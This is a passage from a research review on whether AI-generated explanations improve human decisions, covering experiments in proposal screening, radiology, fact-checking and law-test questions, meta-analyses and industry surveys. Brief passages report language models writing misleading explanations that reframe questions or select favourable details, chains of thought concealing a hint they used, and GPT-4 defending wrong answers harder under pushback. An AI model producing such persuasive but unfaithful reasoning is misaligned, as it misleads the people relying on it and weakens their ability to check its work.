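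### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

The largest field experiment on this question took place at MIT Solve, a platform that runs annual competitions for projects with a social purpose. Lane and colleagues had 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screen 48 proposals submitted to the platform's 2024 competition on health equity. The experts were MIT Solve employees, sponsors or reviewers. Screeners decided whether each proposal should advance to the next round, using a list of criteria that included both factual questions and judgments of quality.

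GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal and named any criteria the proposal failed. The experiment had three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, and the recommendation with a written rationale. Each screener worked under two of these conditions, assigned at random.

In the early draft, the screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal with either form of AI help. On factual criteria, the rationale did not significantly change how they used the recommendation. On criteria that called for judgment, they followed the recommendation 12 points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts and volunteers responded similarly.

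The draft measured how far the AI influenced people and warned that screeners sometimes accepted the rationales uncritically. More influence is an advantage only if the AI's recommendations are right. Yet Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary for business readers, described the condition with rationales as "particularly effective" because people followed the recommendations more often.

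By late 2025 the researchers had added a measure of quality and changed the paper's title. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports on 3,002 decisions by the 228 screeners. Both groups with AI help made better decisions than the group without it. Rationales made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendations, but did not improve their decisions more than the recommendations alone did. There were also signs that rationales led people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

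The 2026 version is more negative. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. The rationales made screeners especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, so they rejected considerably more proposals that a panel of human experts would have advanced. Screeners given rationales were also less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong.

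| Version | Effect of the bare recommendation | Effect of adding a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Early draft | More rejections; no result on quality | More compliance on matters of judgment |
| Late 2025 | Better decisions than without AI | More compliance, no further gain in quality |
| 2026 | Better decisions than without AI | More compliance, and no gain in quality over working without AI |

All three versions describe the same competition and 228 screeners, so the later ones are new analyses, not independent confirmation. In the last two, rationales added nothing useful to the recommendation. Those two differ on whether screeners with rationales still did better than those with no AI, and a result near the border of statistical significance can easily change when researchers analyse the data differently.

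The consultancy Okoone gives figures from the 2026 version in a blog post, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Screeners agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not it gave rationales, and 54% of the time when they didn't see its advice. If these figures are right, the rationales hardly changed how often screeners agreed with the AI, and did harm by changing which recommendations they followed. According to Okoone, screeners with rationales passed fewer weak proposals but rejected more good ones. Rejecting a good proposal in a first round is harder to correct, because nobody looks at it again, while the next round can still eliminate a weak one.

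A panel of four experts set the standard of quality, according to Okoone. Their opinion is a reasonable benchmark for a competition, but it can't show which projects would have succeeded. The written rationales may also have helped the few people who examined them. In the early draft, screeners who clicked more on the AI's factual reasons for rejection overruled the AI more often, particularly when they had a rationale. The rationale may have given them something to check, or people who already disagreed may have clicked more while looking for grounds to object.

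### Three formats for a diagnosis

An experiment with radiologists had a much more favourable result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists had to write their own diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

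One group had no help. The others saw text that GPT-4 had written in one of three formats. The standard output gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, though it averaged 63 words. The differential diagnosis listed the five most likely conditions in order, with a short justification for each. The chain of thought gave step-by-step reasoning before the diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

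| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with no help | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | +5.0 points | 25.0–30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63.3–80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column distinguish wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation from those with an incorrect one. With a chain of thought, every wrong diagnosis had an incorrect explanation.

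Only the chain of thought clearly improved radiologists' performance compared with no help. They also scored 7.2 points higher with it than with the standard output, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists notice and correct GPT-4's errors.

Their figures don't support that explanation very well. Radiologists accepted 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with a chain of thought and 30.6% of those that came with a standard output and an incorrect explanation. The two groups were therefore about equally good at rejecting wrong advice, though GPT-4 did not misdiagnose exactly the same patients in each format.

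A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 gave the radiologists better advice when asked to reason step by step. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly in that format and 15 in the standard one. Each patient counts for 5 percentage points, so the extra correct diagnosis could account for much of the 7.2-point difference, even if none of the radiologists read the reasoning.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of the explanation's format from the effect of GPT-4's accuracy. In a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the chain of thought still did better than the other formats. They also ran an analysis of only those patients for whom GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format. For these patients, radiologists scored 94.0% with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis and 89.6% with the standard output,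 and the chain of thought had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues argue that this comparison leaves out the patients for whom GPT-4's help mattered most. A further group that saw only the final diagnosis from the chain of thought would have shown whether the explanation itself helped.

The result for the differential diagnosis is surprising because doctors learn to consider several conditions to avoid settling on one too early. For three patients, the right condition was on GPT-4's list but not at the top. Yet radiologists adopted the first condition most of the time when it was wrong. The list may have led them to assume that the alternatives had already been considered properly.

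Less experienced readers may be easier to mislead. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), Khanna, Wang and colleagues report an experiment in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with an AI that was right 73% of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. By the accuracy formula from the first section, the explanations would reduce accuracy overall only if the loss on wrong advice exceeded

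0.73 × 6.3 / 0.27 = 17 percentage points.

### Reading the evidence or the explanation

In fact-checking, people can often read the source documents instead of relying on an explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge whether claims were true, some with explanations from a language model and others with passages from a search system. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the group with explanations was faster. But people relied too much on explanations that were wrong.

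The researchers then had the model argue both that the claim was true and that it was false. This reduced overreliance, but people did no better than they did with the search results. Giving people both the search results and an explanation was also no better than giving them the search results alone. Explanations therefore saved time mainly by letting people skip reading the search results, which was safe only when the explanation was right.

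Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied what people do when explanations and source documents are both easy to reach. Each of 208 crowd workers saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, along with a small language model's verdict on each claim and its certainty as a percentage. They could open the two documents behind each verdict on the same page with a click. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the two documents, and a third read no explanation. The researchers chose the claims so that the AI was sometimes wrong and sometimes unsure.

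In every group, participants most often named the documents as the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. People who had an explanation used the documents less, but went back to them when the explanation seemed incomplete or faulty. Participants tended to use the explanations if they trusted the AI more and the documents if they trusted it less.

This pattern is desirable, but the people who most need to look at the documents, those who trust an AI too much, appear to be the least likely to do so. The study also can't measure how much the documents improved decisions, because everyone could see them and it relies on people's own accounts of what was useful.

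The explanations did not make participants more confident. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports average confidence on a seven-point scale of 5.78 without an explanation, 5.70 with an explanation of the verdict and 5.78 with an explanation of the uncertainty. Participants were slightly more confident when the AI was right than when it was wrong, and the difference was statistically significant. In the group that read explanations of the verdict, the averages were 5.81 when the AI was right and 5.59 when it was wrong.

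Outside an experiment, documents are rarely so easy to consult. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model's answers came with links to sources, and people clicked on at least one link only 22–28% of the time. But when the researchers tested their own design on a few volunteers with unlimited time, the volunteers read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers therefore set a limit of five minutes per claim and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Someone with two short documents and enough time may not need an explanation.

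### Puzzles in pictures and arguments in words

Three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the same sort of explanation can fail on one task and succeed on another. The series began with visual puzzles from an intelligence test. Each puzzle shows a grid of nine figures with one missing, and the solver must work out the pattern and pick the missing figure from eight options.

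In the first experiment, 27 people solved each puzzle alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a heat map or an explanation written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could change their answer each time.

| Stage | Correct | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence. Adding the explanation made them more confident, with no further gain in accuracy. With 27 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect on accuracy, but a rise in confidence alone is a bad sign because confident people have less reason to check their answers.

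The second experiment gave 100 people ten puzzles each, in five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and the others saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heat map, or the probability that the AI assigned to each option. The third experiment used questions from the LSAT, the law school test that Bansal and colleagues had also used. It split 80 people into four groups, which saw GPT-5's answer either by itself or with GPT-5's own explanation, an expert's explanation from Bansal's study, or probabilities. In both experiments the researchers selected questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

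| Task and support | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

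People working alone scored 24.6% on the puzzles. All four kinds of AI help roughly doubled that score, and none was significantly better than the others. People with the written explanation corrected the fewest wrong answers, but this difference was not quite significant. The groups also saw answers from different models, so Claude's mistakes may have been harder to spot.

On the LSAT, GPT-5's explanations led people to accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones. Few explanations in any experiment have done both. In Bansal's study, written arguments for the AI's choice made people less accurate when that choice was wrong. Cohen and colleagues found that overall accuracy was significantly higher with GPT-5's explanations than in every other group. The increase in corrections is less certain. Each group made only 80 decisions about wrong answers, so the difference between 47.5%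 and 27.5% comes from 16 decisions. The paper also reports identical test statistics for corrections and overall accuracy, which looks like a copying error.

The group with GPT-5's explanations did better than GPT-5 alone, which scored 60% on these questions. That advantage depends on the high error rate. If people accepted right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rates, they would do better than the model only as long as

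0.892p + 0.475(1 − p) > p,

which means that the model must be right less than about 81% of the time. Another LSAT experiment, from 2025, found no such advantage even with a model that was right half the time. As *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) summarizes it, language-model help improved people's accuracy by 10%, but they still scored 4% below the model.

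Cohen and colleagues first published their work in April 2026 as *The Persuasion Paradox*. They concluded that written explanations increase people's confidence and reliance but do not improve how well people and AI perform together, and sometimes worsen it. They also reported that explanations did worse than probabilities on the puzzles. In the revised version, which has a new title, they note that this difference was not significant and conclude that the best kind of help depends on the task.

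The researchers also became more cautious about their proposed alternative, "selective automation", in which a computer accepts the AI's answer if the AI gives it a far higher probability than the next option, and otherwise leaves the decision to the person. The first version of the paper presented this as the most accurate approach, with a score of 69.5% on the puzzles. But nobody in the experiment had worked that way, and the researchers had calculated the score afterwards from the answers of people who saw probabilities. The revised paper calls it a benchmark and leaves it out of the statistical comparisons. Selective automation would not have helped on the LSAT, where GPT-5 usually gave its choice a very high probability whether or not it was right.

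It is still uncertain why explanations helped with the LSAT but not with the puzzles. The first version suggested that people struggle to turn sentences into spatial patterns, whereas an LSAT question is already in words. But the explanations also came from different models, and GPT-5 may have written better ones than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers had to give it the counts for the first experiment.

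### When written reasoning can be checked

*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) had language models explain incorrect answers and found that the explanations could convince both people and other models. The models often reframed the question or presented only the details that favoured the wrong answer. A reader can detect a reframed question by checking the original, but to detect selective details she has to know what the model left out.

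Everything relevant to an LSAT question fits on one screen. If GPT-5 writes that the passage rules out option C, the reader can check the part of the passage that the explanation refers to. A radiologist can also check a statement about a scan against the scan, although this takes more skill. In both cases, the explanation directs the reader to evidence that doesn't depend on the model. Explanations were useful to lay people in the maze experiments for the same reason.

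When a screener at MIT Solve reads that a proposal is unlikely to have much impact, she is reading an opinion with reasons attached, and she would need to research the project to find out whether the reasons are good. The rationales increased compliance on criteria of this kind, but made no significant difference on factual criteria, where she could look for the answer in the application.

Length and fluency affect readers, but they can't replace such evidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested the style of language models' explanations in experiments with 301 participants. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong. In Anthropic's test, chains of thought that concealed a hint were longer than those that didn't, so readers who take length as a sign of care may trust the least faithful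 explanations most.

Asking the model to justify its answers further doesn't independently check them either. Dylan Walsh, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to validate GPT-4's output while solving a problem. GPT-4 defended its answers more intensely the harder they pushed back. Walsh advises checking the answers outside the chat.

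## What the pooled studies show

Few experiments on explanations are large enough to be conclusive on their own, and their tasks range from beer reviews to insulin doses. A meta-analysis combines their results into one average. It expresses each result as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary.

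*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Adding an explanation to AI advice improved people's scores by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If radiologists each judged 100 X-rays and the standard deviation of their scores was ten, those with explanations would get 0.9 more X-rays right on average. If the scores also followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen radiologist with explanations would outscore one without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

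### Explained and unexplained advice

That estimate comes from 7,706 participants, all of whom had AI advice. Every task had right and wrong answers. Haag left out experiments in which the same people worked first without explanations and then with them, because practice could have caused any improvement.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Typically, researchers had not described how they assigned people to groups, or had dropped more than a tenth of the participants from the analysis. Explanations improved scores by 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, which was not statistically significant, by 0.11 in those with some concerns, and by 0.28 in those at high risk. Only four studies were at high risk, but without them the average falls to 0.07 and its interval, from −0.01 to 0.15, includes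 zero. The better evidence is therefore compatible with no benefit and makes a large average benefit unlikely.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions improved scores by 0.11 and explanations by example by 0.07, while counterfactual explanations lowered them by 0.02. But the interval for examples runs from −0.14 to 0.27, so they could still be considerably better or worse than feature attributions. Chen's experiment, in which similar cases worked much better than LIME, would not have qualified for the analysis because it had no group that received advice without explanations.

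Sorting explanations by type may also group together some that work differently. For example, an AI might highlight a sentence that gives Einstein's birthplace, or a compliment in a hostile film review. Both explanations are highlights, but only the sentence about Einstein lets the reader check the answer. Haag makes a similar point using cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when the form of the information suits the task. If so, the same type of explanation can help with one task and hinder another.

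Haag's figures only partly support his conclusion that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the setting. Chance would account for about half of the variation among the results, and most of the rest came from five results. Without those five, the average was 0.10 and the results were fairly consistent. Explanations seem to have made little difference in most of these experiments and a large difference, for better or worse, in a few. Those few may be the most informative, but the average doesn't show why they differed.

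An earlier meta-analysis had reached much the same estimate with less certainty. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found only nine suitable articles for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They estimated the effect of adding explanations to AI advice at 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. They also calculated that the true effect in a new experiment would probably lie between −0.59 and 0.74. Designers in 2022 therefore couldn't tell from the research whether adding explanations would do substantial good or substantial harm.

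An effect this small is also hard to detect in a single experiment. An experiment with two groups needs about 1,900 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.09. None of the experiments with doctors came close to that size, so a finding of "no significant effect" from any one of them is compatible with the pooled average.

### Better than no help, worse than the AI

Explanations look far more useful when the comparison group has no AI. In Haag's analysis, people with explained advice outscored people with no help by 0.52, or about five X-rays in a hundred in the radiologists' example. But the explained advice included the AI's answer, so the 0.52 reflects the model's accuracy as well as any benefit from the explanations.

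Finding out whether a person adds anything to the AI requires a different comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. For each experiment, they compared how well people did with an AI to how well people did alone, and also to the better of people alone and the AI alone. When people and an AI together do better than either does alone, the result is called complementary performance.

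| Group | Compared with | Analysis | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with explained AI advice | People with no help | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with explained AI advice | People with unexplained AI advice | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| People with AI, explained or not | People alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, explained or not | The better of people alone and AI alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

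On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The figure of 0.64 for the gain over people alone may be inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured studies showing such a gain. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people alone outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. One experiment shows both patterns. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. On photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI again scored 73% and the combination reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also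 good at judging when to trust the AI.

Explanations are meant to supply that judgment, but they apparently didn't in these experiments, since combinations with explanations did not perform significantly better or worse than those without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to put less effort into explanations and more into dividing tasks between people and AI. Their evidence on explanations is less direct than Haag's, because experiments with and without explanations may also differ in their tasks and participants, but it leads to a similar conclusion. Nearly all the AI systems in these experiments predate current language models, so the averages describe how people worked with weaker systems. As models improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and combining the two did worst on tasks where the AI outperformed people.

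### Learning whether the advice was right

In most experiments, participants never find out which of their answers were correct. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, suspected that this explained the poor results. In the August 2026 version, they went back to the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants were told the right answer after each case, which is called outcome feedback. Only ten papers included any. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback.

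Feedback should matter because it helps people learn when to distrust the model. A radiologist who never learns the true diagnosis can judge a heat map only by how plausible it looks. If she does learn it, she may eventually notice that the model is usually wrong when the map highlights the edge of the film. She can then treat odd maps as a warning, even if they don't faithfully show what the model used, as long as they tend to occur with wrong answers.

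The results fit this idea. When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together scored 0.31 below the better of the two alone, and the interval (−0.48 to −0.11) excludes zero. When people had both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together scored 0.3 above the better of the two, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

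The figure of −0.31 compares people who had explained advice with the better of the person and the AI working alone, so it does not mean that explanations lowered people's scores by 0.31. People who override an AI that outperforms them will fall below that benchmark with or without explanations. Across all experiments without feedback, whether or not the advice was explained, the corresponding figure was −0.17.

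The evidence for feedback is also limited. The estimate for explanations with feedback is based on 24 effect sizes from at most ten papers, compared with 148 effect sizes for explanations without feedback. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is correlational, because none of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Researchers who give feedback may also make other choices that favour complementary performance. Bansal, for example, told participants after each answer whether they were right, but had also chosen cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Berger and colleagues ran 12 further models to adjust for other features of the experiments, and the direction of the result did not change. This is reassuring, but 24 effect sizes are too few to separate many overlapping influences.

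Even if feedback helps, many users can't get it. Someone who screens loan applications never learns whether the people she turned down would have repaid, and an emergency doctor may not hear what became of a patient she sent home. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. Feedback is more practical in training, because a hospital can have doctors practise on old cases with known diagnoses before they use a system on new patients. A trial that gave half the doctors feedback during such practice would directly test whether it helps.

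### Why two medical reviews disagree

Two reviews from 2026 counted results from experiments with clinicians instead of averaging them. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) included only studies with at least 30 participants. Thirteen of these measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six (including Jabbour's study of biased X-ray models) found no effect, and two found that explanations made performance worse.

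In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to go wrong when the AI was wrong. Two of those three are also among the five that found an improvement. By the accuracy formula from the first section, this is not a contradiction, and a study can even find no effect while overreliance increases sharply. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and an explanation raises acceptance of right advice by 5 percentage points and acceptance of wrong advice by 20. The change in accuracy is

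0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0 points.

A review would count this as "no effect", but the patients whom the AI misdiagnosed would be much worse off.

The effects on trust were just as mixed. Explanations increased trust or similar attitudes in four studies, reduced them in three and made no difference in three. Less trust is sometimes better, as in two studies where clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained incorrect advice. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend measuring whether trust is appropriate instead of trying to increase it. None of the studies they reviewed examined the effect of giving clinicians feedback on their performance.

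The second review is much more favourable. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported a positive effect, six a mixed effect, four no effect and one a negative effect.

Part of the gap comes from study quality. About two thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of all the studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. Jackson and colleagues would have excluded most of these studies for having too few participants.

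Another part comes from what the researchers compared. Ud Din and colleagues accepted studies that compared AI with explanations to no AI, so some of the 23 positive results, like the figure of 0.52, include the effect of the AI's predictions as well as that of the explanations. One of their examples of a positive effect is a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with AI and heat maps. But it was 87.7% with the AI's prediction alone, and the gain from adding heat maps was not significant. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed after seeing the heat maps, 31% changed for the worse.

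The results also depend on which outcome a study measures. The table shows how often explanations had a positive effect on each outcome that the reviewed studies explicitly measured.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians found the explanation useful for their work | 22 | 91% |
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 76% |
| Clinicians trusted the AI more | 33 | 73% |
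| Clinicians made better decisions | 34 | 68% |
| Clinicians were less likely to accept wrong predictions | 6 | 33% |

Explanations had the best results on measures of clinicians' opinions and the worst on measures of safety. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions, and two of them (33%) found that they did. Both had unusual designs. One showed clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar cases instead of a heat map. In another of the six, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases, even though the researchers had included cases that it had misclassified.

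Explanations may also work better in imaging, where a doctor can check the highlighted area, but the studies at low risk of bias give little support to this idea for heat maps. Besides the study of neurosurgeons, one found that 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. In another, a trial in a working emergency department, 45 doctors saw an AI's predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays and did not change their diagnoses.

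Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples and medical concepts are more promising than heat maps. The two studies they cite as showing that examples improve accuracy had 10 and 16 readers, and in the larger one accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80.9%. Their strongest evidence is a randomised experiment with 118 people in which counterfactual images scored higher than LIME and another heat-map method on trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts. Given these limits and Haag's wide interval for examples, the conclusion is a reasonable hypothesis for a larger trial, but not yet a basis for choosing a system.

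### What an ideal reader could gain

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, the explanation may be poor, people may be using it badly, or the task may leave little to improve. An average doesn't show which of these is true. Guo and colleagues, who also ran the simulated audit for toxic training data, propose a way to tell them apart. They start with an imaginary ideal reader who knows how often each combination of evidence occurs with each correct answer and always makes the best possible choice.

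Suppose 30 of 100 X-rays show an effusion. An ideal reader who knows only this figure will answer "no effusion" every time and be right on 70. If she also sees the images, she is right on 92. The difference of 22 correct answers is the most that better use of the evidence can add, and Guo and colleagues call it the theoretic value of explanation. If this value is close to zero, testing any explanation on that task is a waste of time.

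Next, suppose the ideal reader sees no images, only what ordinary radiologists decided about each patient, and gets 88 right. The images would then add only four correct answers to what those decisions already provide. This is the human-complementary value, and it shows how much room is left for an explanation to help. Finally, the behavioural value is the change in the radiologists' accuracy when they receive the explanation, as measured in an experiment.

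Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader who can already see the model's input and prediction. Software computes the explanation from those two things, so it can't contain any further information about the right answer. Explanations can therefore help only because people don't make full use of the input and prediction. For example, anyone could work out the route through a maze from the maze itself, but a highlighted path makes a wrong answer much quicker to spot.

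One of the two earlier experiments analysed with this method asked participants to recognise fake hotel reviews. Heat maps made with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and showing them two similar reviews raised it by 8 points (4 to 11). People without explanations were poor at the task, which left plenty of room for improvement.

But the experiment also included heat maps that highlighted words at random, and these raised accuracy by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlights contain no information about the review or the model, so the content of the real heat maps can account for at most a few points of their benefit. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully or take the AI more seriously. Models can be far better than people at this task, as in the hotel-review experiment Bansal described, so anything that makes people follow the AI more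 often is likely to raise their accuracy.

In the other experiment, Bansal's on beer and book reviews, the explanations contained almost no information that was not already reflected in people's own decisions. The average effects were correspondingly small, between a loss of 2 percentage points and a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues argue that the researchers could have predicted this by first testing a few people without explanations.

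That explains the missing benefit but not the opposite effects on the beer reviews, where explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. The behavioural value averages over both kinds of case and comes out near zero. Someone who cares mainly about wrong advice would need to calculate it separately for cases when the AI was wrong.

The method also has a practical weakness. No dataset contains enough X-rays to show how often every possible image occurs with each diagnosis, so Guo and colleagues sort images and texts into groups of similar items and treat each group as one signal. The ideal reader's score depends partly on how well the software forms these groups, and a radiologist may see relevant details that the grouping discards.

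Their framework also challenges Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. An explanation can be useful without revealing anything about the right answer. Suppose a radiologist learns from a note beside a diagnosis that the model relied on a blurred area of the film. She can't use the note to verify the diagnosis, but she now has a reason to rely on her own examination of the patient. This is a sound objection to verification as a strict requirement, but it doesn't undermine the weaker claim that explanations people can check have the best record so far.

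### Faithful and unfaithful explanations in the same average

None of these analyses can separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Haag could not test whether the validity of the explanations or the accuracy of the AI made a difference, because most studies didn't report the relevant measures or varied too little. He also could not usefully compare post hoc explanations with inherently interpretable models, because nearly all the studies used post hoc methods.

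Fidelity isn't defined for some of the explanations in these pools. Schemmer and colleagues included arguments that a person had written for the law-school questions in Bansal's experiment, and they also counted confidence scores as explanations. In 12 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, the researchers had made up the AI's advice, so there was no model for an explanation to be faithful to.

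An average of 0.09 could therefore mean that every explanation improved scores by 0.09, regardless of fidelity. It could also mean that half the explanations were faithful and improved scores by 0.20, while the rest were unfaithful and lowered them by 0.02. More faithful methods could roughly double the benefit in the second case, but would not improve end-users' decisions in the first.

Guo and colleagues agree with those who think that an explanation need not be faithful to improve people's understanding, and that being faithful isn't enough. The random heat maps support the first claim, at least for accuracy. Other direct evidence comes from small experiments with deliberately bad explanations, such as the shuffled features shown to eight clinicians choosing insulin doses and the fake explanations shown to three fraud analysts. But random and shuffled explanations often look wrong, so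 these experiments can't show what happens when an unfaithful explanation looks right. To test that, researchers would need to know how a model produces its advice, then give people the same advice with equally plausible explanations that differ only in faithfulness.

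## Surveys, interviews and legal duties to explain

Participants in an experiment usually receive an explanation whether they want one or not. At work, companies decide whether to produce explanations and who gets them, and those people decide whether to look at them. Surveys and interviews can describe these choices, but they can't measure whether the explanations improve decisions.

### Who uses explanations at work

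For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Those who already used explanations of individual predictions mostly gave them to engineers, who used them to check and debug models before release. Of the paper's eight examples, five served engineers and three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, who act on a model's output. None served the people affected by the decisions. Even counterfactual explanations for a model about access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, went to engineers.

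Interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation. Some explanations took too long to compute while a user waited, and others might have revealed private data. Explanations also often contradicted what experts in the field believed, partly because the models had learned accidental patterns.

Many of the organisations treated the experts' views as the standard for a good explanation and tried to make explanations match them as closely as possible. This favours plausible explanations, which may hide the faults that the engineers are looking for.

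Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they may have been unusually interested in explanations. Later surveys suggest the methods have spread. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of those using AI also used some explainability method. The most popular were rankings of features (72%) and SHAP (64%). The survey did not report who read the resulting explanations.

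A third of the AI applications in the survey came from outside suppliers, which was largely why 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. A bank that buys a model can still run SHAP on it, but it may be unable to inspect the training data or retrain the model. Explanations may therefore be less useful to the bank than to a developer.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that practitioners increasingly customise LIME and SHAP to highlight the features most relevant to their audience. This may make an explanation easier to use, but it could also leave out a feature that the model relied on.

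Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations. Respondents could name several goals, and 20 wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to debug a model. Only three mentioned complying with regulations. Twenty-six said the explanations had helped significantly or moderately.

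But many of them had little basis for judging the explanations. Fifteen did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either not evaluated whether the explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were. Fifteen had difficulty explaining the results to end-users, but only four had run a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations helpful may have been more likely to respond.

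Engineers in some industries hardly use these methods. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people who work on article recommendations at nine news organisations. None of the organisations explicitly reported using explainability algorithms, although one interviewee thought that engineers at their organisation probably did. Engineers mostly investigated odd recommendations by hand, such as by checking what a reader had clicked before.

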